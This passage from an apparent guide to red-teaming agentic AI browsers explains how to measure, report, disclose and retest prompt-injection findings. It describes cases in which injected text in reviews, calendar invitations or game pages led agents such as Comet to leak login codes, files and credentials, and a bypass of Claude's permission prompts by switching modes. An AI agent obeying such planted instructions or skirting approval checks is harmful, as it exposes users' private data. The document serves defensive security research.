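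An update can look better than it is if testers only reuse injections that worked on the old model. Some will fail on the new model just because they exploited quirks of the old one, and the new model may have quirks of its own. The old injections are still useful for finding faults that have returned, but a fair comparison also needs a new search for attacks against each version, with the same number of attempts.

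### Why rates in system cards can't be ranked

Developers sometimes publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Each developer chooses its own attacks and conditions, so these rates can't be reliably ranked against each other. Different choices can produce very different rates for the same model, all of them accurate. In one study, Claude Sonnet 5's attack success rate was 2% with the original injections and 31% after adaptation. The adapted rate was 41% for attacks on its answers and 8% for attacks that changed data or settings.

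Before comparing two cards, a reader would need to know:

- how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the rate counts attempts or tasks
- whether the attacks adapted to that model
- what harm counted as a success
- whether the product's other checks were on
- who or what judged the results
- how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed

A model card may also describe the model without the browser around it. The same model could be safer in a browser that blocks unfamiliar sites and more dangerous in one that lets it read every open tab. Ranking two products requires testing both with the same tasks and attack budget, and with the checks set as users would have them.

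## Writing up and reporting a finding

The agent's developers will usually try to reproduce a reported attack before deciding how to respond. A good report lets them do this quickly and separates what the researcher observed from what the researcher thinks could happen.

### From an observation to a finding

Suppose a tester asks an agent to summarise the reviews on a test shop, and an invented customer number turns up in the log of a server on another domain. The tester first has to rule out causes that wouldn't affect anyone else.

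The first step is to repeat the test with a new profile and accounts, default settings and the current version of the product. Something left over from an earlier run, or another extension, could have caused the leak. The version and settings matter because Chromium's developers classify a bug as a security issue only if they know it affects a version and configuration they ship to the public.

The tester then removes one thing at a time, such as the other reviews, the images or a second tab, until everything left is needed for the attack to work. This is harder when the attack works only occasionally. If it succeeds in 4.5% of runs, there is about a 40% chance that 20 runs in a row will fail even when the image just removed made no difference, so the tester could easily conclude that the image was essential. The tester needs about 65 runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

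The control comes next, and it uses the same page with harmless text in place of the injection. If the customer number still leaks, the agent is mixing data from two sites without any attack. That is a separate finding, which may also be worth reporting.

The tester identifies the failed check by working backwards through the check map from the harmful result. The order of events can matter. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet, one version of which produced a warning only after the data had left the computer. A screenshot of the warning would suggest that the check had worked, but comparing the times in the recording and the server log would show that the warning came too late.

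Finally, the report should state what the tester didn't show. LayerX, for example, got agents to copy login details from a plain text file in a test code repository, and warned that a real attack could reach any site where the user was signed in. The warning is a reasonable inference from that result, but LayerX didn't test it on every kind of site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner stated the limits of their action forgery demonstration in the caption under its screenshot, where anyone who sees the picture can read them.

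### Evidence for behaviour that varies

When an attack works only some of the time, researchers should report successes out of total attempts and say which attempts they counted. An attacker can often practise in private. Zenity Labs refined its injection on its own accounts until it worked reliably with many different user requests, and pointed out that a real victim might then see only one attempt. But its post doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell what "reliably" means. Researchers who refine an attack this way should report both how many attempts it took to develop and how often the final version succeeded in new runs.

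The most useful attachments are the server logs, any log from the browser or harness, and an uncut recording that starts with a new session and shows the clock. A recording of a failed run also helps the engineers see where the two runs diverge. All test data in the files should be fictitious, including the account names. Chromium's developers eventually make security reports public, but they withhold sensitive data, such as passwords, if the reporter asks.

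### A model report

This report concerns Larkspur, an invented browser. It contains no injected text.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Larkspur's agent types on unapproved sites without asking if they are in a new tab |
| Version and setup | Larkspur 4.2.1 on macOS, new profile, default settings, March 2–4 |
| Promise | Larkspur's help page says the agent always asks before it types on a site that the user hasn't approved |
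| Attacker's position | Can post a review on a shop that the user has approved, and owns a second domain with a form on it |
| Conditions | The user is signed in to the shop, asks for a summary of the reviews and approves nothing further |
| Expected verdict | The browser asks before the agent types on the second domain |
| Actual verdict | The browser asks if the form is in the current tab, but not if the agent has opened it in a new one |
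| Direct test without an injection | The user asks the agent to type "test" into the form. The browser asked in 20 of 20 runs in the current tab and in 0 of 20 in a new tab |
| Rate with an injection | The customer number reached the second domain in 9 of 200 runs (4.5%, with a 95% interval of 2.4% to 8.3%). In 14 other runs, the agent tried to type it in the current tab, the browser asked, and the test script refused |
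| Control | With a harmless review in place of the injection, 0 leaks in 200 runs |
| Consequence | A stranger who posts a review can obtain a customer number that the shop shows only to the signed-in user |
| Severity argument | High, because one site's private data reaches another after an ordinary request. The low rate is little comfort, since many users' agents may read the same review |
| Not shown | Other operating systems, windows that a page opens by itself, and data other than the customer number. All 200 runs used one injection, so another could have a different rate |
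| Suggested invariant | The agent never types on an origin that the user hasn't approved in the current task, whichever tab or window it is in |
| Attachments | Server logs, recordings of a leak and a blocked attempt, and the pages for the direct test. The injected text goes separately to Larkspur's security team |

An engineer can confirm the fault in a few minutes with the direct test, which works because Larkspur's check depends on the site and not on the user's task. The 200 runs show that an attacker can exploit the fault. Reporting both results also protects against a misleading fix. If Larkspur trained its model to ignore that one injection, the leaks might stop, but the direct test would still fail in every new tab.

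Researchers should send the report through the channel the maker asks for. Chrome reports go through the Google Bughunters site, with the Chrome programme selected, because the developers no longer want security reports sent directly to Chromium's issue tracker. A dated record of every message is useful because disputes about disclosure are often about who said what and when.

### Four disclosure histories

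Chaikin and Sahib, who wrote *Agentic Browser Security*, work at Brave, which makes its own browser and AI assistant. Their attack needed only a Reddit comment and a user who asked Comet to summarise the page. The attacker could get the user's email address and a one-time login code, and take over the user's Perplexity account. Brave's second report on Comet, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), describes injections that reach the model through screenshots.

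Zenity (2026) gave the name PleaseFix to a family of attacks on agentic browsers. In the attack from *PerplexedBrowser*, the user asked Comet to accept a calendar invitation that contained an injection. No code prevented the agent from opening local files, and it sent the contents of one to the attacker's site.

In LayerX's BioShocking attack, the user asked the agent to play a game on a malicious page. The model's refusals failed, and the agent gave the attacker the test login details. LayerX reported this in six products. The fourth case is the Washington team's study of seven browsers.

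| Researchers | Makers told | First report | Main events | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaikin and Sahib | Perplexity | July 25, 2025 | First fix by July 27; retest on July 28 found it incomplete; one-week notice on August 11; apparently fixed on August 13 | August 20, 2025, after 26 days |
| Brave, second report | Perplexity | October 1, 2025 | Notice of publication on October 2 | October 21, 2025, after 20 days |
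| Zenity Labs | Perplexity | October 22, 2025 | First fix on January 23; retest on January 27 found a gap; second fix on February 11; confirmed on February 13 | March 3, 2026, after 132 days |
| LayerX | Six makers | October 20, 2025 to January 26, 2026 | One fix that worked, by LayerX's account | Press coverage by June 29, 2026 |
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner | Seven makers | More than 60 days before publication | Useful replies from three makers | April 2026 |

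Perplexity responded to Chaikin and Sahib within two days. After publishing their finding, the two researchers added a note saying that further tests showed Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and that they had reported it again.

Zenity Labs waited much longer for a reply. Bugcrowd, which handles bounty reports for makers, raised the report to its top priority after 30 days, and Perplexity got in touch after 43. Zenity Labs and Perplexity worked closely together from then on. Perplexity reproduced the attack and rated it critical, and Zenity Labs praised the eventual fix.

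LayerX's dates are harder to interpret because they show when it submitted each report, not when anyone replied or fixed anything. It reported to Perplexity on October 20, to OpenAI and three smaller makers (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) on October 30, and to Anthropic on January 26. It lists OpenAI's product as fixed, Perplexity's report as "Closed / ignored" and Anthropic's patch as failed, and says the three smaller makers never responded. Underhill (2026) covered the attack in *BioShocking AI* on June 29, about eight months after the first report. In *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, Infosecurity Magazine attributed the account of the makers' responses to LayerX and said it had contacted the makers for comment.

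#### Did Firefox decline the Washington report?

Firefox probably didn't decline the report. The team's project page, dated April 15, 2026, lists it both among the makers that declined and among those that hadn't replied. In the paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner wrote that OpenAI had declined, and that Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity hadn't replied. A later University of Washington news release, which Xataka's *Los navegadores de IA llegaron con la promesa de cambiarlo todo* dates to June 30, says that Perplexity and OpenAI declined, while Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond.

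The simplest explanation is that Perplexity declined after the team had finished the paper, and that someone typed "Firefox" instead of "Perplexity" when updating the web page. Both the paper and the later release list Firefox as not responding. Researchers can avoid this kind of confusion by publishing a table with one row per maker and a date for each reply.

### Why makers decline reports, and what researchers complain about

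OpenAI declined the Washington report because it lacked a full end-to-end attack based on prompt injection. Origo's *Súlyos biztonsági hibákat találtak népszerű böngészőkben* (2026) attributes the same objection to Perplexity. The objection is stronger in Perplexity's case because the team found only the preconditions for an attack on Perplexity's Comet, but carried out a theft on OpenAI's Atlas using a simplified injection.

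A maker may also see no harm in the result. According to AI Central, Perplexity at first classified an earlier LayerX report on Comet, called CometJacking, as having no security impact. The best reply to such a decision is short, quotes the maker's promise, and points to the server log line that contradicts it.

Sometimes a maker says that the fault is in someone else's product. Zenity showed that an attacker could use Perplexity's Comet browser to steal passwords from 1Password or take over the user's account, and it told both companies. Zenity says 1Password concluded that the root cause was in how Comet carries out actions. This seems fair, since the attack didn't exploit 1Password directly and Perplexity did address the problem in its browser. Researchers should still tell both makers, because the one whose product isn't at fault may be able to limit the damage.

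Finally, a maker may acknowledge the risk but decide that the feature is worth it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner expected that some makers might deliberately choose functionality over security. Callahan reports in Forkast that some makers declined to patch after Zenity demonstrated attacks on five products in August 2026.

Researchers complain most about makers who don't reply. Three of the six makers on LayerX's list never did, nor did two of the seven in the Washington study. Researchers also complain about unannounced fixes. AI Central reports that Perplexity quietly disabled an interface in Comet after a November 2025 disclosure showed that it gave system-level access without the user's explicit permission. A quiet fix still protects users, but it leaves researchers unsure whether the maker accepted the finding or changed the feature for another reason.

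Almost all of these accounts come from the researchers, and some of the labels are imprecise. "Closed / ignored", for instance, combines two outcomes, since a maker might close a report as a duplicate or as outside the bounty without ignoring it. Researchers who publish a history should quote the maker's stated reason, with permission if the message was private, or note that the maker gave none.

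Readers also need to know what the researchers stand to gain. Brave competes with Perplexity, and Zenity and LayerX sell security products. The Washington team, whose study included Microsoft's Edge browser, acknowledged in its paper that it had received gifts from Microsoft. These interests don't make a finding wrong, but they are a good reason to publish enough detail for an outsider to check it.

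### Choosing a deadline

A disclosure deadline gives the maker a reason to act and means users will learn about the risk even if the maker does nothing. The first message should state the deadline and the conditions for changing it. For an attack like the one on Larkspur, 90 days is a sensible starting point. That is longer than Chromium's 60-day target for getting fixes for High-severity bugs to users, and it leaves time for a retest.

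Zenity Labs' experience shows why the date shouldn't be rigid. If the 90 days began on the day of the report, its original deadline was January 20. Publishing then would have released a working attack three days before the first fix and 24 days before Zenity Labs confirmed the second. After finding the gap in the first fix, it extended the deadline to 120 days, which was reasonable because Perplexity was clearly working on the problem. An extension is harder to justify for a maker that hasn't replied, since waiting longer may only leave users uninformed.

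Brave's 26-day wait was short, but it published only after its tests suggested that the attack no longer worked. Those tests were a bigger weakness than the deadline. For the screenshot attack, Brave sent its disclosure notice one day after the report, and its timeline lists no reply or fix before publication. Publishing without a known fix could be justified if users can easily protect themselves, for instance by turning the feature off, but the researcher should explain the choice.

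If attackers are already using a fault, researchers have a strong case for warning users immediately. They can name the product and the risky feature without describing the attack method.

### When many products share a weakness

If several makers' agents share a fault and one maker fixes and announces it first, attackers may learn how to attack the other makers' users. Researchers should therefore try to contact all the affected makers on the same day and give them the same publication date. Each maker needs the general pattern and the evidence about its own product, but not the details of an unfixed fault in a competitor's product. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, can help researchers who don't have contacts at every company.

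The Washington team told all seven makers at about the time it submitted its paper, and gave each more than 60 days. LayerX contacted Anthropic about three months after it contacted the other makers, possibly because it tested the extension later. That left Anthropic much less time before the attack became public.

When several products share a weakness, researchers also have to decide whether to name them. Trail of Bits left out the names, partly because the flaws affect agentic browsers broadly. Omitting names gives attackers less help, but users can't tell whether they are at risk and other researchers can't repeat the tests. LayerX named all six products, although by its own account only one had a working fix. A reasonable compromise is to name a product once its maker has had fair notice, describe the failed check and the outcome, and withhold the attack steps while other products are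 still vulnerable.

Many other products use Chromium's code, so a researcher who publishes everything on the day Chrome gets a fix could expose users of another browser that hasn't adopted it yet. Chromium's developers hide most security reports from the public at first, but give some makers of those products early access. They make all reports public within about 14 weeks of adding the fix to the code, except for sensitive details.

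### Retesting a fix

A fix may block the reported example but leave the underlying fault in place, as happened in several of these cases. Perplexity's first fix for Brave's report was incomplete, and so was a later one that had seemed to work. Its first fix for Zenity Labs' report stopped the agent from opening local files the way the attack had, but the agent could still reach them through a different form of address.

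LayerX found another example, separate from BioShocking, in Claude's Chrome extension. According to AI Central, Anthropic released a patch on May 6, 2026 that added permission prompts for sensitive actions. Within three hours, LayerX had bypassed them by switching the extension to its mode that skips approvals. The prompts may have worked as designed, but an attacker could avoid them by changing modes.

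A retest should therefore include close variations as well as the original attack. For Larkspur, it might look like this:

| Retest | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| The original injection | The fix doesn't work |
| The direct test in a new tab, without an injection | The model has learned to resist the injection, but the check still doesn't cover new tabs |
| The direct test in a window that the page opens | The fix covers only the reported route |
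| Each of these in every approval mode | The fix depends on a setting that an attacker might be able to change |
| Ordinary tasks on approved sites | The fix blocks legitimate use |

The original injection worked in 4.5% of runs, so the tester needs at least 65 runs without a leak to have good evidence of a change. The direct test needs far fewer runs because it failed every time before the fix.

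The type of fix also determines what a tester should vary. Perplexity eventually wrote a limit into Comet's code that prevents the agent from opening local files regardless of the prompt, so a tester should look for other routes to those files instead of rewording the injection. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation. If a model decides when to ask, new wording is worth trying there.

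The conclusion should cover only what the retest checked. Zenity Labs wrote that the attack it had demonstrated "no longer works", and explained that the new limit on files stops it. An injection might still get the agent to do something else, such as open a site where the user is signed in. If later tests give a different result, the researcher should correct the published post, as Chaikin and Sahib did.

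### Publishing without arming attackers

Other researchers need to be able to check the main claim, which doesn't always require the injected text. For Larkspur, the tester could publish the pages for the direct test, the version and settings, the number of runs, the control and the suggested invariant. Anyone could then confirm that the browser doesn't ask before typing in a new tab. Checking the 4.5% rate does require the injected text, which the tester could share privately with researchers who have a good reason to see it.

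The Washington team's test of whether an agent follows instructions in a web page is a good model. The page's only instruction was to type two harmless words, which was enough to show whether the agent would comply. The researchers published their test pages and prompts because they expected similar attacks to appear anyway and thought the benefit to future users outweighed the risk. They also wrote a plain-language page to help users decide whether to use these products.

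Zenity Labs confirmed that Perplexity's fix worked, then published its injected text with a detailed explanation. Readers can judge the attack for themselves, and users of an updated Comet are safe from that version. But Zenity had announced PleaseFix as a family of vulnerabilities that affects several makers' browsers, and Perplexity's fix doesn't protect users of the others. An attacker could adapt the text for one of those browsers, so it would have been safer to publish the failed check, the recording and the timeline, and withhold the wording.

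If the deadline passes without a fix, the researcher can publish in two stages. They could first tell users which feature to turn off and which promise the product failed to meet. They could then release the test pages and logs once a fix has reached most users, or after a second date announced in advance.
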